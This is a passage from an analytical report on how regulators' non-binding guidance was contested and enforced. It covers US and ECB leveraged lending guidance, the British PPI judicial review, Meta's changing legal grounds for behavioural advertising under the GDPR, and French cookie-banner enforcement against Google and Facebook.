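Still, the large banks also faced demanding stress tests and new capital rules in those years, and either could have made leveraged lending less attractive to them in particular. A comparison with nonbanks can also exaggerate the effect, because nonbanks gained the business that banks lost. Suppose large banks make 60 loans and nonbanks make 40, and then 11 loans move from the banks to the nonbanks. The banks go from making 20 more loans than the nonbanks to making 2 fewer, a change of 22, although only 11 loans moved. Market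 shares avoid this double counting, but they don't show whether total risky lending fell.

It is also unclear why the clarifications worked when the guidance had not. Banks may have misunderstood what examiners wanted. But the agencies published the clarifications with the results of their annual review of large shared loans, so banks learned at the same time what the guidance meant and how examiners were applying it. Kim and colleagues could tell when lending changed, but public loan records do not include what examiners told each bank in private.

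The results are consistent with the formula. The chance that the regulator acts, *q*, is close to one at a large bank where examiners are constantly present. A smaller bank may reasonably expect examiners to pay less attention to its leveraged loans, and a private investment fund has no bank examiners.

### How the business moved to lenders outside supervision

The agencies had wanted to make lending safer, but moving a loan to another lender does not make it safer. Kim and colleagues found no evidence that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks, but they did find that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their growing leveraged lending. A bank that refuses to lend to an indebted company may still lose money if that company fails, because the bank has lent to the nonbank that made the loan instead.

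Capital rules encourage banks to lend to private credit funds, which raise money from investors and lend it to companies, rather than lend to companies directly. According to White & Case's *Migration of corporate lending from banks to private credit*, a bank's loan to a company generally counts at 100% of its value in risk-weighted assets, while a loan to a private credit fund sometimes counts at as little as 20%. If a bank needs capital equal to 10% of risk-weighted assets, lending $100 million directly to a company requires $10 million of capital, while lending the same sum to a fund may require only $2 million.

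In March 2026 the agencies proposed to narrow this gap. For the largest banks, the weight for loans to companies with good credit ratings would fall to 65%. White & Case doubted that this would bring back much leveraged lending, because leveraged borrowers mostly have poor ratings or none.

Officials have started to look more closely at the links between banks and funds. *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026) describes a Boston Fed report which found that bank lending to private credit had grown over the past decade, but that outsiders had limited insight into the market. *Private-credit worries spur Fed review* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Federal Reserve was examining how Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks valued their private-credit loans. It also asked about the banks' total exposure and the quality of the collateral. The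 regulator can still follow the risk through the banks' own books, but it can't examine the funds' borrowers as it would a bank's.

How much of this shift the guidance caused is disputed. Private credit offered borrowers other advantages, such as a quick decision from one lender and no need to share company accounts with dozens of others. Low interest rates after 2008 also drew investors into funds that promised higher returns, and the number of buyouts grew. Federal Reserve staff, quoted by White & Case, wrote only that the guidance "likely contributed" to banks' loss of market share, especially in the riskiest loans. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Kim and colleagues showed that some lending moved after the clarifications, but this doesn't explain private credit's growth over the following decade.

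### How the American guidance lost its force

Banks complained that examiners were treating the guidance as law. At a congressional hearing in February 2018, Representative Blaine Luetkemeyer raised reports that examiners had told banks to treat the guidance as binding and had formally criticised those that departed from it. Such criticism is usually confidential, so these reports are hard to check, and it rarely gives a bank a final decision to challenge in court.

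The challenge that weakened the guidance came through Congress instead. In October 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, responded to a request about the guidance with a letter to Senator Pat Toomey, concluding that it was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That law gives Congress a fast procedure for overturning agency rules and generally requires agencies to send rules to Congress before they can take effect. The three agencies had never sent the guidance to Congress.

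This finding gave banks an official opinion that the agencies had skipped a necessary step, and the banking lobby argued that the guidance had never taken effect. The finding did not mean that the agencies should have written a regulation, or that the six-times figure was wrong. The Congressional Review Act covers many documents that the Administrative Procedure Act exempts from notice and comment, so guidance can be a "rule" under the first law without binding anyone under the second. The GAO also has no power to strike guidance down.

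The agencies could have sent the guidance to Congress, replaced it with a regulation or withdrawn it, but for eight years they did none of these. Their leaders softened their language, however. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, emphasised to Congress in February 2018 that the guidance was non-binding. That month Joseph Otting, who headed the OCC, said that banks had the right to make leveraged loans as long as they had the capital and management to do it safely.

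In September 2018 the three agencies and two other financial regulators announced, in a general statement on guidance, that examiners would no longer criticise a bank for "violating" guidance, only for breaking a law, regulation or order. The agencies also intended to use fewer numerical thresholds and to treat any that remained as examples. Two industry groups, the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, then petitioned them to make these promises binding, and in 2021 the agencies adopted regulations that did so. The regulators kept their power to judge whether a loan was safe.

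On 5 December 2025 the OCC and FDIC (2025) rescinded both the guidance and the clarifications. They called the guidance "overly restrictive" and said it had pushed lending to nonbanks and covered loans to financially strong companies. They also cited the GAO's finding. They attributed the whole shift in market share to the guidance, a more confident claim than those in the research. Bloomberg Law's *US Bank Regulators Ease Post-Crisis Curbs on Leveraged Loans* (2025) linked the decision to bankers' complaints that regulation was sidelining them while private credit grew.

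The two agencies replaced the guidance with eight general principles that omit the six-times figure and the seven-year test. Under these principles, banks should still consider whether a borrower can reduce its debt "over a reasonable period", define leveraged loans consistently and examine the assumptions behind a borrower's forecasts. Examiners still review loan ratings, so they can fault a bank for a reckless loan, but they now have to explain what is wrong with it without pointing to a published number. The agencies also promised to take public comments before issuing any further guidance on the subject.

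The Federal Reserve did not join the OCC and FDIC in withdrawing the guidance. It declined to comment at the time, according to Banking Dive, which quoted an analyst who expected it to follow. In July 2026 its website still carried the *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2013) without a withdrawal notice, and the Federal Reserve does not appear to have rescinded it since. Mayer Brown's *Leveraged lending guidance withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) called it an open question whether the Federal Reserve's version has any legal effect. White & Case doubted that Federal Reserve examiners still treat the guidance as more than advice.

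Two banks that make the same loan may face different published guidance because they have different supervisors. A single banking group can face both sets of guidance, since the Federal Reserve supervises the parent company and the OCC supervises the bank it owns. The difference may be small in practice.

### Capital charges in the euro area

The European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014. In May 2017 it published its own guidance on leveraged transactions, with thresholds similar to the American ones. A loan generally counted as leveraged if the borrower's debt exceeded four times EBITDA or if an investment firm owned the borrower. The ECB expected loans to borrowers with debt above six times EBITDA to remain exceptional.

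Banks objected that a single threshold ignored differences between industries and would shift business to competitors the ECB did not supervise. Many continued to arrange loans above the threshold. The ECB spent several years on inspections and private discussions before it warned banks more openly. In March 2022 it wrote to their chief executives that the banks were still taking too much risk in leveraged lending, and that it could respond with capital charges.

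The ECB could make this threat because European law lets it set an additional capital requirement for each bank every year, based on its assessment of the bank's risks. Deutsche Bank's requirement rose by 0.2 percentage points, to 2.7% of risk-weighted assets, from January 2023, and the bank attributed the increase to the ECB's assessment of its leveraged lending. News reports said BNP Paribas also faced a capital charge for these loans. The ECB publishes only the total additional requirement for each bank, so outsiders can't tell how much is due to leveraged lending unless the bank discloses it.

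Unlike the American pressure, these charges are binding. The bank must hold the capital or ask the ECB's review board or the EU courts to overturn the decision. The ECB imposed the charges under its power to set capital according to risk, not as a punishment for departing from guidance, although the guidance had described which loans it considered risky. To challenge a charge, a bank would have to show that the ECB had misjudged its risks, which is harder than showing that the guidance was not law.

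An increase of 0.2 percentage points can be expensive because it applies to all of a bank's risk-weighted assets, not only to leveraged loans. The invented bank above pays €36 million a year for its charge. That is more than its profit from the disputed loans if they earn €20 million a year, but less than a fifth of it if they earn €200 million. The bank also has more reason to cut risky lending if the ECB lowers the charge as that lending falls, because each loan it gives up then saves money. If the charge stays the same regardless, the bank has little reason to give up any loan that is profitable on its own.

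It is hard to tell whether the charges changed what banks did. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, buyouts became more expensive, and demand for leveraged loans fell in both Europe and America. A decline in lending at Deutsche Bank or BNP Paribas after January 2023 would therefore be weak evidence that the charges had worked. A better test would compare banks that received a charge with similar banks that did not, as Kim and colleagues compared groups of American lenders. No such comparison appears to have been published for the euro area.

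The ECB (2026) announced on 26 June that it had reviewed about 130 guides, reports, letters and methodologies on banking supervision and discontinued around 40 of them as outdated or no longer relevant. It stressed that its publications communicate expectations "in a non-binding manner" and create no new legal obligations, and it relabelled them on its website to make this clearer.

The ECB was still reviewing the leveraged lending guidance, which it had grouped with texts that may need deeper revision. It planned to complete its assessment by the end of 2026 and promised a public consultation on any substantial changes. The review is part of a wider effort to make European supervision more efficient, so it does not necessarily mean the ECB now agrees with the banks about the six-times threshold. If the ECB withdraws the guidance, it could still impose capital charges, but banks would have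 less warning of which loans might lead to one.

### How long the two disputes took

The figures below run from the publication of each guidance, in March 2013 and May 2017.

| | United States | Euro area |
|---|---|---|
| Time to binding act | None on the public record | About 68 months, to the capital charge at Deutsche Bank |
| Time to changed conduct | About 20 months at the most closely supervised banks | Not established; the guidance was still in place after about 115 months |
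| Time until the regulator gave up its reading | About 152 months for the OCC and FDIC; no withdrawal by the Federal Reserve after about 164 months | Review still under way |

The American figure of 20 months is how long large banks took to begin cutting back, and the practice did not end then. Other banks did not adjust, so any dispute they had with their regulator lasted until the regulator gave up. For the euro area, a later study might show that banks changed their lending soon after the 2022 warning or the charges, which would mean they took closer to five or six years to change.

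## Rulings that made the interpretation binding: payment protection insurance and Meta's advertising

The ECB could raise a bank's capital requirement without asking a judge whether its view of leveraged lending was correct. Regulators without such a power usually need a ruling on the disputed interpretation from a court or another authority that can bind the company. British banks conceded within weeks of such a ruling on payment protection insurance. Meta lost several rulings on personalised advertising and changed its legal argument before it asked its European users for consent.

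### How British lenders sold payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's repayments if they fall ill or lose their job. It suits some people, but many policies had exclusions that made them poor value or useless to the buyer. *The impact of PPI mis-selling on the Financial Ombudsman Service* (Thomas, 2016) described how some bank employees earned six times more commission on a loan if they sold PPI with it. Some sellers effectively told customers that the insurance was compulsory, and many customers did not know they had bought it. Between 1990 and 2010 lenders sold at least 45 million policies for £44 billion in premiums.

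Lenders sometimes charged the whole premium at the start and added it to the loan. If a customer borrowed £5,000 over five years and the bank added £1,000 for insurance, the customer paid interest on £6,000. If the customer repaid the loan after two years, three-fifths of the cover was unused. A proportionate refund would have been £600, but many policies refunded less. A central question in the dispute was whether the seller had to explain this aloud.

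The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the predecessor of the Financial Conduct Authority, took over regulating insurance sales in January 2005. It applied broad principles like those its successor uses, including fair treatment of customers, alongside detailed rules on selling insurance. By August 2010 it had brought 24 enforcement actions over sales of payment protection insurance (PPI), with fines totalling £12.6 million. The average of about £525,000 per action was unlikely to deter a large bank from selling such a profitable product.

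### What the regulator published in August 2010

By then, the dispute was mainly about how banks answered complaints. If a bank rejects a complaint, the customer can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free alternative to the courts. In the year to March 2009, the ombudsman sided with the customer in 89% of PPI cases. The service's chairman had warned the FSA in July 2008 that only a tiny fraction of the people who deserved compensation were complaining.

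The FSA first published a list of common sales failings in September 2009. After two consultations, it issued its final measures on 10 August 2010, to take effect on 1 December. The FSA's *The assessment and redress of Payment Protection Insurance complaints* (2010) combined three kinds of document:

- An open letter listed common failings in past sales and linked them to the FSA's principles and detailed rules.
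- New provisions on complaints told firms to assume that a customer would not have bought the policy if the sale was seriously flawed, unless the evidence showed otherwise.
- Guidance told firms to look for recurring problems behind the complaints and to consider compensating affected customers who had never complained.

The FSA had proposed the assumption about flawed sales as guidance. It then made the assumption an "evidential provision", a type of rule whose breach counts as evidence that a firm has broken another rule. It thought a rule was more likely to change firms' behaviour. The package was therefore not purely guidance, but it depended on an interpretation the banks disputed, that the principles had required more of sellers since 2005 than the detailed rules did.

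The FSA estimated that the complaints provisions would cost the industry between £0.8 billion and £1.3 billion over five years. It put the cost of the wider package at £1.1 billion to £3.2 billion, mostly compensation for people who had not complained.

### The banks' argument

In October 2010 the British Bankers' Association (BBA) asked the High Court for a judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. Nemo Personal Finance, a lender that had sold more than 15,000 policies, supported the challenge.

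The BBA's most practical argument was that a firm had done enough if it obeyed the detailed rules. For a sale in person, these rules required the seller to provide a written summary of the policy and say that it was important to read it. The FSA now expected a seller who praised the policy's benefits aloud to also explain its drawbacks, including a poor refund. A bank could therefore have followed every detailed rule and still owe compensation. The BBA argued that the FSA had already decided how far to take each principle when it consulted on the detailed rules, so it could not use those principles to demand more.

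This is a reasonable thing for a bank to want, because banks design their training and sales procedures around the published rules and need to know when they have complied. The BBA also had some evidence that official views had changed. In 2006 the ombudsman had rejected a complaint about an unfavourable refund because both the contract and the policy summary disclosed it. The BBA contrasted this with later decisions against firms that appeared to have provided a proper summary.

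Parliament let the FSA decide which of its rules customers could sue over, and the FSA had excluded the principles. The BBA also argued that a breach of a principle therefore could not lead to compensation by any other route, including a complaint to the ombudsman. Nemo added that Parliament had created a special procedure for widespread mis-selling, that this procedure needed approval from the Treasury and Parliament, and that the FSA had unlawfully avoided it.

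### Complaints on hold

The FSA's measures took effect on schedule in December 2010, but many customers saw no benefit. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Review 2010* (2011), some businesses kept handling PPI complaints as usual during the case, while others effectively stopped, although firms normally had eight weeks to respond to a complaint.

CMS Law-Now's *PPI Judicial Review* explains that the FSA never formally waived its deadlines, but told industry bodies in writing that firms might reasonably put on hold complaints directly affected by the case. Banks seem to have interpreted this permission broadly. In January 2011 the Financial Services Consumer Panel (2011) accused them of using the litigation as an excuse for a "blanket suspension".

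The delay created a large backlog. The Financial Ombudsman Service received 104,597 new PPI cases in the year to March 2011, more than twice as many as the year before, and could not resolve many of them because the banks behind the challenge would not fully cooperate. It still had well over 100,000 cases to work through after the challenge ended. The banks kept the disputed money for longer, but postponing a payment is worth much less to a bank than avoiding it.

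### Why the High Court rejected the challenge

In *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority* (2011), Mr Justice Ouseley dismissed the whole challenge on 20 April, three months after a four-day hearing.

Ouseley thought the BBA had misunderstood how the principles and detailed rules fit together. The principles were the "ever present substrata", and the rules applied them to particular situations. A firm always had to comply with both. The FSA had explained this in its Handbook, warning that other rules and guidance did not cover everything the principles required. He saw no legal error in a regulator writing both kinds of rule and intending them to work this way.

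The FSA's examples helped to persuade Ouseley. No detailed insurance rule specifically prohibited a firm from selling PPI to a customer it knew could never claim. The BBA replied that the principle of integrity would still apply to such a sale. But if that principle could apply alongside the detailed rules, Ouseley saw no good reason why the principles of fair treatment and clear communication should not.

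The FSA accepted, however, that it could not use a principle to contradict a rule. For example, its rules specified what a policy summary could contain, so it would have had difficulty using a principle to demand an extra item. But no rule prohibited telling customers about a poor refund during a sales conversation, so a principle could require that.

Ouseley rejected the BBA's argument about compensation on narrower grounds. He held that the exclusion only stopped customers from suing over a breach of the principles. The ombudsman had a separate duty to decide what was "fair and reasonable", taking account of regulators' rules and guidance, and Ouseley thought that ignoring the principles would break that duty. He also rejected Nemo's argument, because he thought it would be absurd for a regulator to have fewer powers as a problem became more serious.

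The banks' most sympathetic complaint was probably that the FSA was applying new standards to old sales. But they argued in court about the meaning of the legislation, and did not ask the court to decide whether the FSA had broken a promise to them. Ouseley saw the new measures mostly as a change of emphasis. The American argument about unfair surprise might not have helped the banks either, since the FSA had published critical reports on PPI sales in 2005, 2006 and 2007.

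The FSA had also made its interpretation easier to defend. In November 2010, after the BBA had started the case, the FSA clarified that a common failing usually involved a breach but did not prove one, and that firms still had to consider each sale individually. The BBA saw this as something of a climbdown.

Ouseley stressed in his ruling that the text on customers who had not complained "remains guidance". But the banks had lost their legal reason for disregarding it, and CMS Law-Now warned firms that the regulator could "hook" a departure from guidance to a binding rule and take action under that rule.

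### Why one ruling moved the whole industry

The BBA had 21 days to appeal, but the banks stopped acting together before the deadline. Lloyds withdrew on 5 May and set aside £3.2 billion for compensation (InsureReinsure, 2011). Its chief executive, António Horta-Osório, had only recently joined, so he could acknowledge the misconduct without defending his own record. The economist Kay wrote in *Cautionary lessons on ethics from yet another bank fiasco* that competitors felt he had let them down but abandoned their own defence. Barclays also withdrew, and on 9 May the BBA confirmed that it would not appeal (Mortgage Solutions, 2011).

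The case affected every bank because the BBA had challenged the interpretation itself, not the facts of one sale. If a single bank had lost over one badly trained salesman, the others could have replied that their own staff behaved better. After this ruling, any bank that used the BBA's argument had little hope of success. In the formula for open contest, the ruling raised *w*, the chance that the regulator's interpretation is upheld, for the whole industry.

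The ombudsman then made it easy to apply the ruling to individual customers, because an ombudsman's decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. A bank that rejected valid complaints would therefore face thousands of binding decisions, and customers would not need a lawyer to get them. The Federal Trade Commission had nothing comparable when it sued debt-settlement businesses one at a time.

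In a statement welcoming the banks' decision, the FSA (2011) told them to "get on with" handling all complaints. It still gave extra time to the three banks with the largest problem, Barclays, Lloyds and Royal Bank of Scotland. According to Out-Law News (2011), they had until the end of August 2011 to decide the complaints they had put on hold, and until 1 January 2012 to return to the normal eight-week limit. Barclays paid, without further investigation, everyone whose complaint it had put on hold, and described this as a goodwill gesture, not an admission of liability.

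The payments show that conduct changed during 2011. Monthly payments rose from £28.6 million in April to £246.5 million in August and £535.5 million in December, according to the FCA's *Monthly PPI refunds and compensation*. By the end of 2019, the total since January 2011 had reached £38.3 billion.

This was far more than expected. InsureReinsure compared the banks' early provisions with an FSA estimate of £4.5 billion. That estimate seems to be the sum of the two highest figures in the FSA's forecast, although the FSA had warned that they could not strictly be added together. Firms paid about £22.6 billion in the first five years alone.

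The High Court settled whether banks had to take the principles into account, but its ruling does not explain all of the compensation. Most customers still had to find out that they could complain, and Thomas found that claims management companies, which pursue compensation for a share of the proceeds, had prompted the vast majority of claims. A later Supreme Court ruling on excessive sales commissions gave customers another reason to complain. The FCA also advertised a final deadline of August 2019, and it reports that firms paid more than £9.1 billion during that campaign.

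### Contractual necessity and Meta's advertising

Meta's dispute began with a choice between legal grounds. Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six grounds to use personal data, and Meta relied on three of them at different times:

- **Consent** means that the user freely agrees and can refuse.
- **Contractual necessity** means that the company has to use the data to perform its contract with the user. An online shop, for example, needs an address to deliver a parcel.
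- **Legitimate interests** means that the company has a good reason to use the data, and the user's interests do not outweigh it. The user can object.

Facebook and Instagram choose advertisements partly based on records of what people do on their services and elsewhere. When the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, Meta, then called Facebook, asked users to accept new terms that described a personalised service, including advertising. It argued that it needed the data to provide what the contract promised. Users who rejected the terms could not keep using the service.

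The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints the same day on behalf of users in Austria and Belgium. It argued that Meta was forcing people to consent and presenting that consent as a contract.

The European Data Protection Board published draft guidelines on contractual necessity in April 2019 and adopted the final version that October. The Board concluded that companies generally do not need behavioural advertising, which relies on tracking what people do, to perform a contract for an online service. For example, a social network can show a user their friends' photographs without it. The Board accepted that advertising may fund a service, but did not think this made the tracking necessary to the contract. Meta did not change its advertising or the legal ground it relied on for it.

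### The Irish regulator agrees with Meta and is overruled

The Irish Data Protection Commission leads most European investigations of Meta because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. In a draft decision of October 2021, the commission disagreed with the Board's approach. It reasoned that Meta could in principle rely on the contract because personalised advertising was central to the bargain between Facebook and its users. It proposed fining Meta €28 million to €36 million, but only for failing to explain its use of data clearly enough.

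Ten other national regulators objected. The Board settled the disagreement with binding decisions on 5 December 2022, under the same procedure as in the WhatsApp case. It rejected contractual necessity as a ground for Meta's behavioural advertising. In final decisions adopted on 31 December, the Irish regulator fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram, and gave it three months to comply.

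The Board had therefore written the guidance and then settled the dispute about it. This was lawful, but it gave Meta a fair reason to want a court's opinion. In the PPI case, by contrast, a judge who had not written the principles decided what they meant.

The fines were also small for a company of Meta's size. Its worldwide revenue in 2022 was about $117 billion, so it took in €390 million in less than a day and a half. Spread over the 55 months since the GDPR took effect, the fines came to about €7 million a month. If the disputed practice earned Meta more than that in Europe, it was profitable despite the fines.

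### A new legal ground for the same advertising

Because of the decisions, Meta stopped relying on the contract as its legal justification for behavioural advertising on 5 April 2023 and began to rely on legitimate interests. European users willing to fill in a form could now object, but Meta continued to show behavioural advertising to everyone who did not, so nothing changed for most people.

This was possible because the Irish decisions had ruled out contractual necessity as a legal ground for behavioural advertising but had not prohibited the advertising itself. A regulator that rejects one legal ground may have to start again when the company chooses another.

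On 4 July 2023, the Court of Justice ruled out most of the remaining legal grounds for using personal data for personalised advertising without consent. The case, C-252/21, began with an order by Germany's competition authority against the way Meta combined data from different sources. The Court held that a company can rely on contractual necessity only if using the data is objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose. It doubted that personalised content met this test, since Meta could offer an equivalent service without it. On legitimate interests, it held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the company to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent.

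The judgment did not immediately change what users saw, but it left Meta with little choice except to rely on their consent. On 1 August the company announced that it intended to ask users for consent, without giving a firm date.

On 14 July, Norway's regulator had already used an emergency power to ban Meta from showing behavioural advertising to people in Norway on either of the two rejected grounds. The ban ran for three months from 4 August. When Meta continued, the regulator announced a penalty of 1 million kroner (roughly €90,000) a day from 14 August, and an Oslo court refused to suspend the decision. Even if the penalty had applied every day until the ban expired on 3 November, it would have reached only 82 million kroner. Meta continued the advertising, and the penalty by itself did not make it change its legal ground.

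But Norway could also ask the Board to extend the ban. On 27 October 2023 the Board instructed the Irish regulator to prohibit behavioural advertising based on contract or legitimate interests throughout the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Three days later, before the Irish regulator had imposed the ban, Meta announced a new model for Facebook and Instagram.

### "Consent or pay"

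From November 2023, users could either consent to personalised advertising or pay at least €10 a month (Fortune, 2024) for a version without advertisements. This was the first real change in Meta's conduct, because users now had to choose before Meta used their data for advertising.

The dispute then turned to whether people could consent freely if refusing cost money. In an April 2024 opinion, which Meta later failed to have annulled, the Board favoured offering a further option free of charge. The European Commission pursued a similar question under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms. Since March 2024 that law has required Meta to obtain consent before it combines personal data from different services, and to offer a less personalised but equivalent service to people who refuse.

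In July 2024, the Commission told Meta that, in its preliminary view, the model broke this law. In November 2024, after numerous exchanges with the Commission, Meta reduced the price of the subscription and added a free option with less personalised advertising, which let users refuse full personalisation without paying or leaving. Meta made these changes before the Commission had issued any binding decision.

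On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission reasoned that Meta had offered no equivalent free alternative and that the subscription was too expensive to give people a real choice. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) explained that the decision covered only March to November 2024. The Commission continued to examine the newer version.

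BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, objected that this version was still misleading because Meta showed the less personalised option later in the process and described it in unclear, non-neutral language. It reported that Meta made only minor changes after the April 2025 decision, under the threat of further periodic penalties.

In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced that, from January 2026, Meta would offer EU users a choice between fully personalised advertising and sharing less data for more limited personalisation. The Commission said Meta's social networks had not offered such a choice before, which suggests that it did not regard the November 2024 option as an effective choice. BEUC remained critical in March 2026. No binding decision on the 2026 version appears to have followed by early December 2026.

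### Meta's case

Meta can fairly point out that its lead regulator, the Irish authority, agreed with it until the Board intervened. Under the GDPR, companies that operate across Europe deal mainly with one authority, and in 2021 Meta's accepted the legal basis it was using. Following the Board's guidelines would have meant giving up a profitable practice that the Irish regulator considered lawful in principle.

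The text of the GDPR was also open to interpretation. It refers to what is necessary to perform "a contract", and Meta's contract described a personalised service. A regulator that divides this service into a social network and optional advertising is, in a sense, deciding what the company sells. A company could reasonably ask a court whether privacy law gives regulators that power.

Meta's defence of "consent or pay" is stronger still. In July 2023 the Court of Justice wrote that users who refuse consent should have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Newspapers in several European countries already charged readers who refused tracking, and some national regulators had accepted this in principle. Meta introduced a fee four months after the judgment, and officials then objected to the model. In *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?*,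 Barczentewicz also criticised the Commission for saying it was willing to disregard the economic harm that enforcement causes companies.

These arguments support some stages of Meta's conduct better than others. Its reliance on contractual necessity was defensible while the Irish regulator shared its view, even though the Court of Justice later took a position close to the Board's. The switch to legitimate interests looks more like an attempt to preserve the advertising, because Meta asked users for consent only after losing on that ground too. The Court had said that a company could charge an appropriate fee, but it had not said how much would be appropriate or whether a platform with hundreds of millions of users also needed a free option. Meta had a reasonable argument about the fee, which was a new dispute rather than a continuation of the old one.

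### How long the two disputes took

The PPI figures start from the FSA's policy statement of August 2010, and the Meta figures start from the Board's final guidelines of October 2019.

| | Payment protection insurance | Meta's advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Time to binding act | About 8 months, to the High Court's judgment | About 39 months, to the Irish decisions |
| Time to changed conduct | About 12 months, to the deadline for complaints on hold | About 49 months, to the introduction of "consent or pay" |

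Counting from the FSA's first list of sales failings in September 2009 would make the PPI figures about 19 and 23 months. The ombudsman may have issued binding decisions on individual complaints before the judgment, but these did not settle the question for the industry. For Meta, counting from the draft guidelines of April 2019 would add six months to each figure.

Meta stopped relying on contractual necessity after about 42 months, but that changed only its legal ground, so the table uses the date it began asking for consent. The table leaves out the free options of November 2024 and January 2026 because the 2019 guidelines did not call for them. Under the Digital Markets Act, which the Commission enforces directly, the first binding decision on Meta's advertising came about 13 months after the relevant duties took effect.

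## Checking a whole market: cookie banners and opt-out signals

European regulators spent years on the advertising of one company, Meta. The rules on cookies cover almost every website, so a ruling against one site leaves thousands of others to check. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some keep a login or a shopping basket working, while others let advertisers recognise the same person from site to site. European law generally requires consent for any cookie that the service does not need.

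In 2019 the French and British privacy regulators both published guidance against banners that make refusing cookies harder than accepting them. Google and several trade associations openly disputed the French guidance. Most websites kept an "accept" button in front of a settings menu without arguing for it, so the cookie campaigns involved much more silent non-compliance than open contest.

### Why one case cannot reach thousands of websites

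Suppose 10,000 websites each earn an extra €5,000 a month from a banner that hides the option to refuse, and the regulator can finish 20 cases a year. Each site then gains €60,000 a year and has a 0.2% chance of facing a case in that year. Only a fine above €30 million would deter it, and no regulator would impose that on a small publisher. If the regulator could check every site and always won, a fine just above €60,000 would be enough.

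Cookies suit this kind of checking because anyone can test a website from outside. A program opens the page in a clean browser, lists the cookies that appear before it clicks anything, then refuses consent and lists them again. A person still has to decide which cookies serve advertising and whether a pale "refuse" link is as easy to use as a bright "accept" button.

### France: a partial defeat in court

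The French data protection authority, the CNIL, adopted guidelines on cookies on 4 July 2019. They included the principle that refusing consent must be as easy as giving it, and they prohibited "cookie walls", which block visitors who do not accept cookies. According to JD Supra, nine trade associations sued on 18 September, arguing that the CNIL had gone beyond the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law that covers cookies.

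On 19 June 2020, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État (2020), sided with the associations on cookie walls, ruling that the CNIL could not use guidance to impose a general and absolute ban. The court did not decide whether cookie walls were lawful, and it upheld the CNIL's guidance on the other disputed points, including the principle about refusal.

Meta got no such answer when it sued over the European Data Protection Board's non-binding opinion. The Conseil d'État also considered the French guidelines "soft law" that creates no obligations, but it reviewed them anyway because such guidelines strongly influence what companies do. The French associations got a ruling nine months after they sued, and no company had to risk a fine to get it.

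The CNIL then dropped the ban and became more specific about refusal. In a recommendation published on 1 October 2020, it strongly advised websites to make refusing as easy as accepting, and on the same screen, for example with two buttons of the same format. The CNIL gave them until the end of March 2021 to adapt.

### Google's argument

The CNIL had already fined Google €100 million in December 2020, partly for setting cookies without consent, and ordered it to tell visitors to google.fr more clearly what cookies were for and how to refuse them. Google added the information, and the CNIL closed the order in April 2021. But visitors could accept cookies with one click and still needed at least five actions to refuse them.

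The CNIL opened a second case, and its *Deliberation of the restricted committee No. SAN-2021-023 of 31 December 2021* (2021) records Google's defence. Google argued that no law required refusing cookies to be as simple as accepting them, that the CNIL had gone years without drawing this conclusion from the same text, and that guidance could not create new requirements. It also argued that each company could choose its own method, and that Google's let people refuse through a "Personalize" button.

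The argument had some support in the text of the GDPR, which requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it but doesn't say the same about refusing it. The CNIL relied instead on the requirement that consent be freely given. It reasoned that people visit many sites quickly, so a longer route to refusal pushes them towards accepting. It said that its recommendation merely illustrated this existing duty, and that the Conseil d'État had already approved the principle.

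Google also asked the CNIL to refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice. The CNIL replied that it could not because it was not a court. It also did not accept that the Irish regulator should lead the case. The CNIL was enforcing the cookie rules, which fall outside the GDPR procedure under which the Irish regulator had led the dispute over Meta's legal ground for advertising.

In February 2021, the CNIL's secretary general wrote to Google that its proposed banner did not meet the legal requirements and that it should add an "I refuse" button. The letter was not binding, but the CNIL later treated Google's decision to carry on after receiving it as a sign that the breach was deliberate, which counted towards the fine.

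### Were the fines large enough?

The CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million. Refusing cookies on Facebook took three actions, according to Reed Smith. DW's *France fines Google, Facebook over cookies* reported that both companies had three months to change their banners or pay €100,000 for each day of delay.

The decision contains enough figures for a rough test. The CNIL estimated that France contributed between €580 million and €640 million a year to the net income of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It also cited a study in which the share of computer users who consented fell from 70% to 55% once consent had to be explicit. If Google's French profit fell by the same proportion, about a fifth, an easy refusal button would cost it roughly €11 million a month. That estimate is probably too high, because search advertising depends heavily on what people type.

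On that estimate, the €150 million fine equaled nearly 14 months of the gain. Google launched its new button about a year after the grace period ended, so the fine may have taken back most or all of what it earned in that time. The daily penalty came to about €3 million a month, less than the estimated gain, so it could not have stopped the practice by itself.

But Google also had to consider that if it refused, the CNIL could fine it up to 2% of worldwide turnover. Alphabet's turnover was more than $182 billion in 2020. The CNIL also declined to explain how it calculated fines, citing European case law that warns against a simple formula because companies could then compare the penalty with the profits from breaking the law.

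Google told the news agency AFP that it would comply. In *New cookie choices in Europe*, published in April 2022, Google announced equal "Reject all" and "Accept all" buttons on Search and YouTube, first in France and then in the rest of the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Facebook added a button to allow only essential cookies, and the CNIL closed its case on 11 July 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert.

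The fines were probably not the only reason Google changed its banner. Shortly before the change, on 28 January 2022, the Conseil d'État upheld the €100 million fine from the first case, which weakened Google's hope of overturning the second fine. The ruling raised *w*, the chance that the regulator wins, in the formula for open contest.

### What changed on French websites

After 125 online checks, the CNIL sent less prominent websites 94 orders to comply, in three waves during 2021. It closed each order once the site had corrected its banner. It reserved fines mainly for large companies that, in its view, knew the rules and could follow them at once. From 2020 to 2022 it imposed eight sanctions over cookies, totalling €421 million.

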